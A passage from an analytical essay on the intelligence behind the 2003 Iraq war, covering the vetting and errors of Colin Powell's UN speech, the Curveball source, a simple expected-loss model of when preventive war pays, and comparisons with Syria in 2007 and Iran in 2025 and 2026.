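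Ten of the fifteen committee members backed these findings. Republicans on the committee had wanted it to also examine statements by members of Congress, including Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. A senior committee aide told the Los Angeles Times (*Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*) that the report was "the most political of all the reports the committee has done" and that it was hard to establish what officials had known at the time. But readers can check many of the comparisons themselves, because the speeches and large parts of the estimate are now public.

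The 2008 report does not contradict the earlier findings of no pressure on analysts, because officials can exaggerate an estimate without influencing the people who wrote it. Rovner argues that officials who have committed themselves to a controversial policy have a strong incentive to exaggerate, or to press the agencies for public support. A president could ignore his analysts, but their backing is unusually persuasive because the public assumes that analysts have secret information. The White Paper fits this argument well. White House officials asked for it months before any senator asked for an estimate, although the agencies themselves wrote it and removed the caveats.

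### Had the government already decided?

The best-known evidence of political pressure on the intelligence is the Downing Street memo, the minutes of a meeting Blair held on 23 July 2002. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, had just been to Washington. According to the minutes, he reported that the Americans now saw military action as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy."

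The memo is good evidence of how Washington looked to a well-informed ally seven weeks before Durbin wrote his letter. It is weaker evidence that anyone was altering intelligence, because it is an aide's summary of Dearlove's impressions. Tenet later wrote that Dearlove had objected to the word "fixed" and had meant that officials around Cheney were using the evidence carelessly, especially on al-Qaeda. Those at the meeting also discussed what would happen if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction on the first day of a war, so they evidently thought he had some.

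Other evidence suggests that the policy came before the estimate. Cheney said on 26 August 2002 that Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados concludes from declassified documents that the campaign for public support began before the agencies delivered their findings.

Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East at the time, also argues that the administration used intelligence to sell a decision it had made for other reasons. In an article quoted by Duck of Minerva, he points out that neither Bush nor Rice read the whole estimate before the war. According to the staff who kept the copies, only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before they voted.

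Pillar is an important witness, but he is not neutral, because he also supervised the White Paper. The officer in his post told the WMD Commission that, given the intelligence analysts had, he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion about Iraq's weapons. This is compatible with Pillar's later criticism, because a government can choose war for its own reasons while its analysts make an honest mistake that happens to support its case. The officers who wrote the estimate said that policymakers had never discussed its conclusions with them and had pressed them only to meet the deadline.

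### Reforms to sourcing and confidence language

The agencies changed several of the practices that had failed. In September 2004 the CIA began giving analysts fuller descriptions of its human sources, and the National Intelligence Council now requires agencies to check the reliability of any source whose reports they contribute to an estimate. Congress created a Director of National Intelligence that December, partly to make the agencies share more information. From 2007, estimates included a page explaining their terms, and a 2015 directive gave words such as "likely" a numerical range (55 to 80 per cent) and barred analysts from combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence. These rules would have made it harder to rely on a known fabricator or to express "high confidence" in a weak case. They offer less protection against a political climate like that of 2002. The Carnegie Endowment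 had proposed giving the head of intelligence a fixed term of, for example, six years, so that a president could not dismiss him for unwelcome conclusions, but Congress left the president free to dismiss the new director at any time.

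## Vetting the public case: Colin Powell at the United Nations

Before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he spent several days at CIA headquarters removing claims he thought were weak. He was free to drop anything and dropped a great deal, but most of the important claims he kept about Iraq's weapons were wrong.

### From the White House draft to the final text

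The speech began as an answer to Iraq's December declaration to the UN. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, asked the CIA to write a public response, then sent the first version back because it was less detailed than the October estimate. On 24 January the council's staff asked for more material because they thought the nuclear case was weak. They apparently treated the weakness as a problem with the draft, not as a reason to doubt the nuclear claim.

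The CIA's drafters learned only on 28 January that Powell would be the speaker. Peter Bergen, a CNN analyst, writes that President Bush chose Powell because the public believed him. In a Gallup poll taken before the speech, 63 per cent of Americans trusted Powell on Iraq policy and 24 per cent trusted Bush.

Vice President Cheney's office sent Powell's speechwriters a document of more than 40 pages laying out the case it wanted him to make, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. Media Matters' *NY Times downplayed Powell's responsibility for false weapons claims in U.N. address* (2005) cites a report that Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, wrote the original draft, and that Powell and CIA director George Tenet rejected it as "exaggerated". Senate investigators never requested the Cheney document, and the CIA refused to give them its early drafts,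 so it is hard to tell who introduced some of the errors.

The review began on 29 January. According to Prados, Powell relied on a State Department team and his chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, brought in CIA specialists to present the evidence on each subject. Libby and Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, reportedly pressed to include particular charges.

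A State Department official said Powell's rule was that "single source information did not go in the speech". One CIA analyst and one other official who worked on the speech had never heard of this rule, and the speech did not follow it. Powell told the council that "sources" had described an Iraqi missile brigade hiding biological warheads in palm groves. The CIA could later produce only one report of this, from a single informant.

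The review did remove some bad claims. In one draft, Powell was to say that the aluminium tubes were so delicate that rolling one under his hand would deform it. Energy Department engineers said this was untrue of a hard alloy tube more than 3 mm thick. Another draft used a photograph of a man with "marks on his arm" as evidence that Iraq experimented on prisoners. Powell did not mention the marks in his speech, but he still made the accusation.

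Cheney's staff also wanted Powell to tie Iraq directly to the September 11 attacks, according to Vanity Fair, but he did not. The night before the speech, Tenet worried that Powell's staff had cut too much about terrorism, although the CIA's own terrorism specialist had just read and approved that section.

### The State Department's written objections

On 31 January, INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, gave Powell a scorecard on his draft speech. Five stars meant a "smoking gun", and one meant a claim was plausible but not strong. The analysts considered 38 items weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them.

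On 3 February INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed seven remaining problems. The drafters fixed three but left in the claim about the tubes' precision, two stories about hiding things from inspectors, and the use of "we know" to present informants' reports as fact. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares the memos with the speech. The table shows some of the claims Powell kept.

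| What Powell told the council | What INR had written |
|---|---|
| Saddam's son Qusay ordered the removal of banned weapons from the palaces. | Weak. |
| Iraqi agents were driving key files around the countryside in cars. | Weak, then "highly questionable". |
| A missile brigade was hiding biological warheads in western Iraq. | Weak, then "highly questionable". |
| Intelligence agents took the place of weapons experts at one facility. | Not credible. The inspectors were scientists and would ask about physics or microbiology. |
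| Officials issued a false death certificate for a scientist and hid him. | Weak, though "not implausible". |
| A dozen experts were under house arrest at one of Saddam's guest houses. | "Highly questionable". |

None of these would have mattered much alone, but Powell used them to argue that Iraq was running an organised campaign of concealment. He introduced several with the assurance that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources."

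### Six claims and what became of them

In the part of his speech on mobile laboratories, Powell described Curveball, without naming him, as a chemical engineer who had supervised a mobile germ factory and had been there when an accident killed 12 technicians. He said three other people supported the story. One was the former Iraqi major whom the DIA had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. INR did not challenge this part of the speech. The doctor who had met Curveball in 2000 objected in an email the day before the speech, but his objections did not reach Powell. After the war, investigators found no mobile plants, and the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports.

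Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes, which were in fact for rockets. He then said that Iraq's tolerances far exceeded "U.S. requirements for comparable rockets". INR had told him two days earlier that the most comparable American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. The CIA preferred to compare the Iraqi rocket with the Astros, which had looser tolerances. INR replied that the Astros was not made of high-strength aluminium and that Iraq had copied its rocket from one fired from aircraft, as the Mark 66 is. INR did concede that Powell could fairly call the tolerances "suspiciously tight", but he made the less defensible comparison with American rockets instead.

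Powell also said that Iraq wanted to make magnets weighing between 20 and 30 grams, the same as those in its old centrifuges. Some of the old magnets weighed about 24 grams, but they were made of a different, stronger material. The old centrifuges were also much wider than the tubes, so their magnets would not have suited the tubes.

In the first intercepted conversation Powell played, two officers worried that inspectors would see a "modified vehicle". INR thought this was almost conclusive evidence that Iraq was hiding something prohibited. But it believed the vehicle had more to do with anti-aircraft missiles, and was uneasy that the edited transcript made listeners think of longer-range missiles.

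In Powell's version of the second recording, from 30 January, an officer at headquarters told a unit to "clean out all of the areas" and "make sure there is nothing there". In the State Department's own translation, he told the unit only "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack*, which The Intercept quotes, says Powell decided to add his own interpretation to the script.

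The change mattered because, as Powell himself told the council, Iraq had promised the inspectors on 20 January that it would search for more old warheads. A government keeping that promise would send an order to inspect the scrap areas. A former Iraqi officer later said that commanders had been under orders since 25 January to certify that their units had no banned weapons. The officer on the tape also told the unit to destroy the message, which is harder to explain innocently, so Powell could have played the tape, translated it accurately and still called it suspicious.

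Powell showed a satellite picture of 15 bunkers at Taji and said that four held chemical munitions. He cited a decontamination truck parked nearby as one of the "sure signs." INR had pointed out that such vehicles are water trucks with ordinary uses. In response to a passage in the draft speech about suspicious activity involving one of these trucks, INR added that Iraq had plausibly explained the activity to inspectors as an exercise with conventional explosives, where a fire truck would be normal.

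A second picture showed the bunkers on 22 December, with the truck gone and the inspectors arriving. Powell said this raised the suspicion that Iraq had been tipped off, according to the official transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (White House, 2003). He thus treated both the truck's presence and its absence as evidence of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons since 1991.

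Powell was also mistaken about another depot, al-Musayyib, which he said Iraq had used to move chemical weapons for at least three years. State Department speechwriters had based this claim on a CIA note about activity there going back to 1999, but the intelligence showed only possible weapons movements, and only in the spring of 2002.

**Drones.** Powell said that drones fitted with spray tanks were "an ideal method for launching a terrorist attack using biological weapons". INR marked the phrase as weak, but it stayed in the speech. Air Force intelligence had correctly been telling Pentagon officials since August 2002 that Iraq's small drones were designed to carry cameras, jammers and similar equipment. Most analysts also thought the drones were mainly for conventional missions, although the October estimate had not made this clear.

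According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Powell said that Iraqi intelligence and al-Qaeda had met at least eight times at very senior levels since the early 1990s. His most serious charge came from a captured al-Qaeda commander, who said Iraq had offered two of the group's associates training in chemical or biological weapons.

Dozens of CIA analysts had worked on this part of the speech, and the agency later produced 64 reports to support it. INR sent Powell a separate memorandum on the subject, but nobody gave the CIA a copy. The training story came from a source whom the agencies soon discredited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. In the Congressional Record (2006), a senator summarising the post-war findings described one meeting between Osama bin Laden and a low-level Iraqi representative, which led to no cooperation.

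### Warnings about Curveball on the eve of the speech

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said he warned McLaughlin, crossed out the passages of the speech based on Curveball's reports, and telephoned McLaughlin's aide. McLaughlin could not remember the warning, and the aide remembered neither the call nor the marked-up draft.

Another CIA officer, whose job was to protect the agency's sources, partly supported Drumheller's account. He told the WMD Commission that Drumheller had come to him with doubts about using Curveball and had said the Germans thought the man was a "flake". The officer said he put this in an email to another of McLaughlin's aides. He did not recall Drumheller crossing anything out.

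In a memorandum on 3 February, McLaughlin's office asked Drumheller to find out where Curveball was and what might happen in the days after the speech. It mentioned the danger of "unwelcome surprises", such as Curveball talking to the press. So McLaughlin's office saw Curveball as a risk, though the memorandum dealt more with embarrassment than with whether his story was true.

Drumheller and Tenet also disagreed about their telephone call the night before the speech. Drumheller said Tenet called at about midnight for the number of another foreign intelligence service, and that he told Tenet then that the German reporting had problems. He recalled Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying that he was exhausted. Tenet said he called in the early evening, got the number and heard nothing about Curveball. Even by Drumheller's account, the warning was brief and vague, and an exhausted Tenet could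 easily have missed how serious it was.

McLaughlin replied publicly in April 2005 that he would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had made such doubts clear to him. He argued that Drumheller's division should have issued a formal notice at once if a German official really had called Curveball a possible fabricator in autumn 2002. He also asked why nobody had objected in the spring of 2003, when the CIA arranged for Curveball to see photographs of the two captured trailers. Drumheller later wrote that "a pile of documents two feet high" supported his account.

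The evidence partly supports both men. Several people remembered Drumheller's doubts, and written warnings about Curveball circulated inside the CIA. But nobody has produced a document in which Drumheller plainly told McLaughlin or Tenet that Curveball might be a fabricator, and a senior officer who believed this had good reason to write it down. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed any doubts on to Powell.

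The doctor's email survives, so it is easier to trace. He questioned using Curveball as the "backbone" of the case and noted that the major "was deemed a fabricator". The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force invited him to talk it over, but added that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". According to the doctor, the deputy chief told him that evening that the speech was too far along to raise the matter. The deputy chief thought he might have said so, but only to spare the doctor's feelings. He believed the analysts had already heard and dealt with these concerns, and he took the word "fabricator" as an exaggeration.

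An official from Defense HUMINT, the DIA's human intelligence branch, could have settled that last point. He knew about the formal notice on the major and attended two of the review meetings. But the draft did not say whose source the major was, and the official did not realise that the major was the man in the notice.

### Why a sincere review failed

Powell relied mainly on the CIA to check its own judgments. Its weapons analysts had written much of the October estimate, supplied material for the speech and then vouched for it, as they did for Curveball when McLaughlin asked about him.

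The same dependence affected what Powell knew about Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law. Powell told the council that Iraq had admitted making the nerve agent VX only after Kamil defected. He did not mention that Kamil had also said Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Asked about this in 2006, Powell said, "I only knew what the intelligence community told me." Kamil had said the same in a CNN interview that anyone on Powell's staff could have found.

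Disagreements inside an agency could also disappear before its experts joined the vetting. Powell showed pictures of a truck convoy at the Amiriyah vaccine institute and said the agencies almost never saw such a thing there. Several analysts at the agency that interpreted the pictures believed the activity was routine. One had raised this informally with his supervisors, but the agency officially considered the convoy unusual and had no procedure for an independent review.

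Powell's demand for corroboration was sensible, but a second source who is only repeating the first adds nothing. INR similarly wrote that in Iraq's case multiple corroboration "hardly guarantees authenticity of information".

The reviewers also checked each claim separately to see whether a report supported it. But many of the claims seemed convincing only to someone who already believed that Iraq had the weapons. For example, a truck parked beside a bunker looks like a decontamination vehicle to an analyst who assumes the bunker holds nerve gas, but it could be a fire engine if the bunker holds ordinary shells. Removing the weakest ten or twenty claims could not expose a mistake that all the others shared.

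Even INR largely accepted the assumption. Its analysts thought there was an even chance that Iraq had smallpox as a weapon. They gave five stars to the passages on Iraq's past deceptions, and suggested that Powell ask why anyone should trust Iraq's denials when it was still lying about the past. They were excellent at finding bad evidence in the draft, but nobody had asked them to write an alternative speech explaining the same photographs and tapes as if Iraq had disarmed.

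### The reception and Powell's later judgment

Prados notes that the speech is generally seen as one of the administration's most effective steps in winning over the press and the public. The Gallup figures show why Powell was a good choice of speaker, but they predate the speech, so they cannot show how many minds he changed.

Powell had less success in the Security Council. Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary, called the speech "a most powerful and authoritative case", but his government already supported Washington. China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, thanked Powell, said he wanted the inspections to continue, and proposed that governments give the inspectors their evidence to check on the spot. The council never passed a resolution authorising the invasion.

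Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri (2003), complained in a letter two weeks later that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes and Iraq had been given seven to reply. He called the speech a collection of fabrications and lies. Because the letter came from Saddam's government, it persuaded few people who did not already agree.

In May 2004 Powell said that the sourcing was "inaccurate and wrong, and in some cases deliberately misleading". He also accepted that the errors affected credibility, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *State Dept. warned of errors in case-for-war speech*. He learned of the CIA's doubts about Curveball only later that year, when Tenet called to say they would appear in the Senate's report. In 2005 he said it had "devastated" him that people in the agencies had known some sources were bad and had not spoken up. He later demanded that the CIA and the Pentagon explain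 why nobody had told him about Curveball, but he also blamed himself, writing "My instincts failed me" in a passage quoted in The Week's *Kofi Annan's memoir*.

The Intercept argues that Powell knowingly deceived the world. Its best evidence is the altered translation and the sentence about the rockets, since Powell had the correct information on both. It also cites Wilkerson's recollection that Powell wondered how they would feel if American troops marched from one end of Iraq to the other and found nothing. That remark suggests that Powell had doubts, not that he knew the weapons did not exist, and he is unlikely to have spent days removing false claims from his speech if he was planning to deceive the council. But he knew that his analysts still objected to parts of the speech when he told the council that he was giving it "facts".

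## Deciding whether an estimate justifies preventive war

Even with a perfect estimate, President Bush and Tony Blair would have had to decide whether to invade Iraq. Analysts can give the probability that a weapons programme exists, but leaders must also judge how much harm the programme would do, how much of that harm an attack would prevent, and what harm and expense the attack itself would cause.

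### The probability at which an attack pays

Let *p* be the probability that the programme exists and *L* the harm it would do. An attack prevents a share *s* of that harm and causes losses *C*. If the programme does not exist, the attacker suffers a further loss *F*, for example in credibility.

A government that does nothing expects a loss of *pL*. A government that attacks pays *C* whatever it finds. It also suffers the harm that the attack failed to prevent if the programme exists, and pays *F* if it doesn't. Its expected loss is

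*C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Attacking pays only if this is smaller than *pL*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*sL* + *F*)

Suppose *L* is 100, *s* is 0.5, *C* is 20 and *F* is 30. The threshold is then 50 divided by 80, or 62.5 per cent. The analyst who did not know about Iraq's rocket put the chance of a nuclear programme at 80 per cent, which is above the threshold. One round of inspections that found nothing lowered her estimate to 55 per cent, which is below it. If she had known about the rocket, her estimate would have been about 35 per cent before the inspectors arrived.

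The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| The attack prevents 90 per cent of the harm | 42% |
| The attack prevents 25 per cent of the harm | 91% |
| The attack costs 40 | 87.5% |
| The attack costs 60 | Over 100% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 9% |
| The harm is 10,000 | 1% |

When *C* is greater than *sL*, the threshold is above 100 per cent, and attacking is not worthwhile even if the programme certainly exists. The result also depends on whose losses the government counts. If it ignores the deaths of Iraqis, for example, *C* looks much smaller.

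### The one per cent argument

The last row of the table resembles an argument that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, American officials worried that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Cheney said that even if the chance was only 1 per cent, the government had to respond as if it were certain. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) calls the invasion the paradigmatic application of this doctrine.

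Great effort to prevent a small chance of an enormous disaster is reasonable, but the argument omits, among other things, that an attack can also cause disasters. Suppose *L* is 10,000 and the attack has a one-in-ten chance of causing an equally bad disaster. That adds 1,000 to *C* and raises the threshold from 1 per cent to 21 per cent. This was a real possibility in Iraq because, according to the October estimate, Saddam might attempt attacks on the United States if he thought his regime was about to fall.

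*L* also has to be an average of the harm from everything that might follow from the programme, weighted by probability. For Iraq to destroy an American city, it would have had to finish a bomb, and Saddam would have had to use it or give it away despite the risk of retaliation. If the chance of all that was one in a hundred, *L* was a hundredth of the harm of losing a city. Cheney's original example concerned al-Qaeda, which had no country to lose and was much harder to deter.

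A government that attacked whenever the chance was 1 per cent would also have to attack many countries. If fifty states each had a 1 per cent chance of hiding such a programme, the government would fight fifty wars, and at least forty-nine of them would probably be mistakes. The United States never applied the rule consistently. The chance that North Korea was working on a bomb was much higher than 1 per cent, but the Bush administration did not attack it.

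### How rational states can fight mistaken wars

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Yale political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a government can attack an innocent country without having reasoned badly. In their model, a state decides whether to pay for new weapons that will make it stronger only after a delay, during which its rival can attack. If the rival can see the decision, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, and there is no war. If it cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once they are finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

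A simpler game than theirs shows how this happens. It uses the numbers from the first example. Arming costs the target 8 and gains it 10 if nobody attacks, and an attack hurts the target equally whether or not it has armed. If the target never armed, the rival would never attack, so the target could arm safely. If the target always armed, the rival would always attack, and the money spent on arming would be wasted. Neither side can therefore do the same thing every time.

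In equilibrium, the target arms 62.5 per cent of the time, which makes the rival indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The rival attacks 20 per cent of the time, because the target then has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10, which just offsets the 8 it gives up by arming. Since the rival cannot tell whether the target has armed, 37.5 per cent of its attacks fall on an unarmed target, even though neither side has made an error in its reasoning.

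More effective attacks make preventive wars more likely to be mistaken. If an attack prevents 90 per cent of the harm instead of 50, the target arms only 42 per cent of the time, so 58 per cent of attacks hit a country that is not arming.

Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain why the United States invaded Iraq but not North Korea. They argue that after the easy victory of 1991, Washington expected few losses in an invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi bomb would have ended any chance of removing Saddam by force, so it would have greatly changed the balance of power. The attacks of September 2001 also made American leaders less confident that they would detect a threat in time and more afraid of the consequences if they didn't. A war with North Korea would have been much more destructive because of its conventional weapons. Those weapons also left the United States with few military options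 even before North Korea had a bomb, so getting one would change the balance of power less.

Debs and Monteiro add that explaining the decision this way does not mean endorsing it. A government can follow the rule correctly while using poor estimates.

### Lake's objections

David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the numbers were so bad that the theory fails to capture what happened. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argued that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad formed self-deluding beliefs. He made three main objections in his 2013 reply to Debs and Monteiro.

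Debs and Monteiro's theory depends on a government that cannot tell whether its rival is arming, but Lake wrote that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were unsure whether Iraq was arming and feared finding out too late. Lake is probably right about chemical and biological weapons, because hardly anyone in government expressed doubt about them. Debs and Monteiro have a better case on the nuclear programme, because National Security Council staff thought the nuclear section of Powell's draft speech was weak.

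Lake also found it puzzling that Saddam did not try to prove his innocence when he faced almost certain war. Debs and Monteiro replied that it is hard to prove a negative. Neither side gave much weight to the concessions Iraq made in early 2003, or to evidence that frightened officials kept obstructing inspectors after Saddam had told them to cooperate.

Lake's remaining objection, about the cost of the war, is harder to answer. A preventive war is rational only if it removes the threat at a low enough cost. According to Lake, the administration defined success as removing Saddam and did not consider the anarchy that might follow or the cost of governing Iraq. He suspected the omission was deliberate, because a realistic figure would have lost the public's support. If so, the government left its best estimate of *C* out of the calculation. An article in Washington Monthly made the related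 point that the theory does not clearly explain why the United States occupied Iraq for years.

### What the war cost

Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, said in September 2002 that a war might cost 100 to 200 billion dollars. The White House distanced itself from that figure, and its budget director suggested 50 to 60 billion at the end of the year. By 2014 the United States had spent about 815 billion dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a 2008 book, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the eventual cost at 3 trillion. They included decades of care for wounded soldiers, interest on the debt and losses to the wider economy, so their total depends much more on assumptions than the Congressional Research Service's does.

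Almost 4,500 American and 179 British service members died. The Iraq Inquiry estimated that at least 150,000 Iraqis, and probably many more, had died by July 2009, most of them civilians. More than a million people had to leave their homes.

In the first example, the threshold rises above 100 per cent if the attack costs more than 50, two and a half times the assumed 20. The real war cost more than ten times what the budget director had suggested. The invasion might therefore have been a mistake even if Iraq had possessed every weapon in the October estimate.

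Supporters of the war can reply that *C* should also include the war's benefits, such as ending the rule of Saddam, who had killed very large numbers of Iraqis and started two wars. That is a fair point, but it is an argument for removing a tyrant, and its strength does not depend on whether he had hidden weapons.

### The option of waiting

The rule compares attacking with doing nothing, but in March 2003 the inspectors were still at work. A government could have waited for their results before deciding.

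If the analyst's estimate is 80 per cent and the other numbers are as in the first example, attacking at once has an expected loss of 66 and never attacking has one of 80. Her government could instead wait for one round of inspections, which would find a real programme 70 per cent of the time. The inspectors then have a 56 per cent chance of finding something, in which case the government attacks, for a total loss of 70. They have a 44 per cent chance of finding nothing, in which case her estimate falls to 55 per cent and the government does not attack, with an expected loss of 55. The expected loss from waiting is therefore about 63.

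Waiting is therefore better than attacking at once if the loss from delay is less than about 3, or roughly a seventh of the loss from the war. The IAEA wanted another two to three months, and American agencies thought Iraq was probably at least five years from a bomb, so there was little risk that Iraq would get one during a short delay.

Waiting did have drawbacks. The United States and Britain had a large army in the Gulf, and summer heat would have made it very hard for their troops to fight in protective suits. Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only under threat of invasion, and the United States might have found it hard to renew that threat after sending its troops home. Debs and Monteiro also argue that a rational leader could have doubted that more information would help, since no inspector could prove that Iraq would not arm later.

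A government whose threshold for attacking is 1 per cent gains nothing by waiting for such inspections. It will attack if the estimate is 80 per cent, and still attack if a search finds nothing and the estimate falls to 55 per cent. This may help explain why the inspectors' results made so little difference in Washington.

### Would correct intelligence have prevented the war?

"Correct intelligence" could mean that analysts somehow discovered Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, or that they honestly reported suspecting Iraq had them but having little good evidence. The second was probably the best they could have done in 2002.

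A lot of evidence suggests that the war would have happened even without the mistaken estimate. British officials already thought in July 2002 that Washington had more or less decided on war, and Bush never read the full estimate. In August 2004 he said that he would still have invaded knowing what he knew by then. Blair told the BBC in 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam but would have needed different arguments. The inspectors' reports are stronger evidence than these later remarks, because the invasion began less than two weeks after the Security Council heard the IAEA's correct finding on the nuclear programme.

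Bush and Blair needed other people's consent to go to war. The Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23, and Senator John Rockefeller, who voted for it, said in 2004 that Congress would not have done so if it had known the truth. Karl Rove, Bush's political adviser, wrote in his 2010 memoir that he doubted the war would have happened without the weapons issue. He thought the administration would probably have looked for other ways to constrain Saddam. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons as the one reason everyone could agree on. In Britain, the government's legal case depended on Iraq's failure to disarm, so Blair could hardly have joined a war fought only to change the regime.

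Bush, Rove and Rockefeller all had reputations to protect. Bush had reason to insist that the war was right with or without weapons, Rove to insist that the administration had sincerely believed Iraq had them, and Rockefeller to blame the intelligence for his vote to authorize the war.

Proof in autumn 2002 that Iraq had disarmed would probably have kept Britain out of the war and made the vote in Congress much harder to win, though Bush might still have tried to go to war. An honest estimate without such proof would probably have changed less. Jervis thinks a reasonable assessment would still have been that Iraq probably had active programmes, and Debs and Monteiro point out that people still disagreed ten years later about whether Al Gore would have invaded. An honest estimate might still have meant fewer votes for war and strengthened the case for giving the inspectors more time.

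### Syria's reactor in 2007

In spring 2007 Israel showed the White House photographs of a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. American analysts had high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor and that North Korea had helped build it. Intelligence officials said in an April 2008 briefing that they had only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no work on a warhead.

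Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies judged that it had a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor, and by his own account nobody else at the decisive meeting agreed. Israel destroyed it on 6 September 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

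The building did not look suited to generating electricity or to research, and the intelligence officials said they believed it was for weapons. Their low confidence reflected how much evidence they had, not how likely they thought a weapons programme was, a distinction that readers of the Iraq estimate could not make.

A strike on Al Kibar had a much better case under the rule above than the invasion of Iraq. Because the target was one building, bombing it would set the project back a long way, take only hours and need no occupation. But after Iraq, a second American attack on a weapons programme that proved not to exist would have been extremely damaging, so *F* was much larger for the United States than for Israel.

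### Iran in June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. When reporters asked President Trump about this in June, he replied, "I don't care what she said", as Just Security's *Why War?* recounts. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American bombers later joined in.

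The dispute over Iran differed from the one over Iraq because it was about whether Iran meant to build a bomb. In 2002 analysts were guessing about whether Iraq had any enrichment programme, whereas by 2025 the IAEA had measured Iran's uranium. By May Iran had about 409 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, up from about 275 in February and enough for nine weapons if enriched further. The DIA thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in probably less than a week.

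Israel said that its estimate of the threat from Iran justified a preventive attack. Its military claimed that Iranian scientists were secretly developing all the parts of a nuclear weapon, and that Iran had decided to hurry after Israel crippled its ally Hezbollah in 2024. Israel also expected Iran to increase its arsenal from about 2,500 ballistic missiles to 8,000 within two years, which would have made a later attack much more dangerous for Israel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within a year, or perhaps a few months. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* contrasts his claim with the long-standing American consensus.

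John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, did not find the lack of an order from Khamenei very reassuring. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards to the one-yard line, where nobody would doubt that it wanted to score. His argument has force, because if Iran needed only days to produce the uranium, a warning that it had decided to build a bomb might come too late. But a country can also stop just short of a bomb on purpose. A large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would help Iran bargain even if it never built a bomb, so the stock was much better evidence of what Iran could do than of what it had decided.

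Some critics thought the American agencies had been too trusting for years. Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* argues that the agencies reached their 2007 conclusion that Iran had halted its weapons programme only by changing the definition of such a programme. Their definition did exclude Iran's declared enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb.

After twelve days of war, Trump announced that the strikes had achieved "total obliteration". A leaked DIA report estimated, with low confidence, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months, but other American and Israeli officials were more optimistic. The bombing appears to have disabled the two working enrichment plants. Most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived in tunnels at Esfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose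 an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. Two days later the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said the agency did not see "a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". By then Iran was further from a bomb than before the first attack because it had lost its main enrichment plants.

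Officials gave several reasons for the war. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. The DIA had estimated in 2025 that Iran might need until 2035 to develop such missiles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a shield behind which it could make a bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway, that Iran would then hit American forces, and that striking first would save American lives.

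Hegseth's reason was the usual one for preventive war. Iran was reportedly making 100 missiles a month and was still working at a deeply buried site near Natanz, so an attack would become harder the longer Washington waited. Rubio's reason was closer to pre-emption, but the Iranian attack he feared would have been a response to an Israeli attack that Washington could have tried to stop.

Continuing negotiations was also an option. American and Iranian negotiators had met three times in February, and on the 27th Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was within reach. Iran had reportedly offered to pause enrichment for years and to accept broad inspections. An American official said afterwards that Iran was not serious and had refused to discuss its missiles. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms agreements, thinks Washington gave up too early. Technical talks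 were due the following week, so waiting for them would have done little harm.

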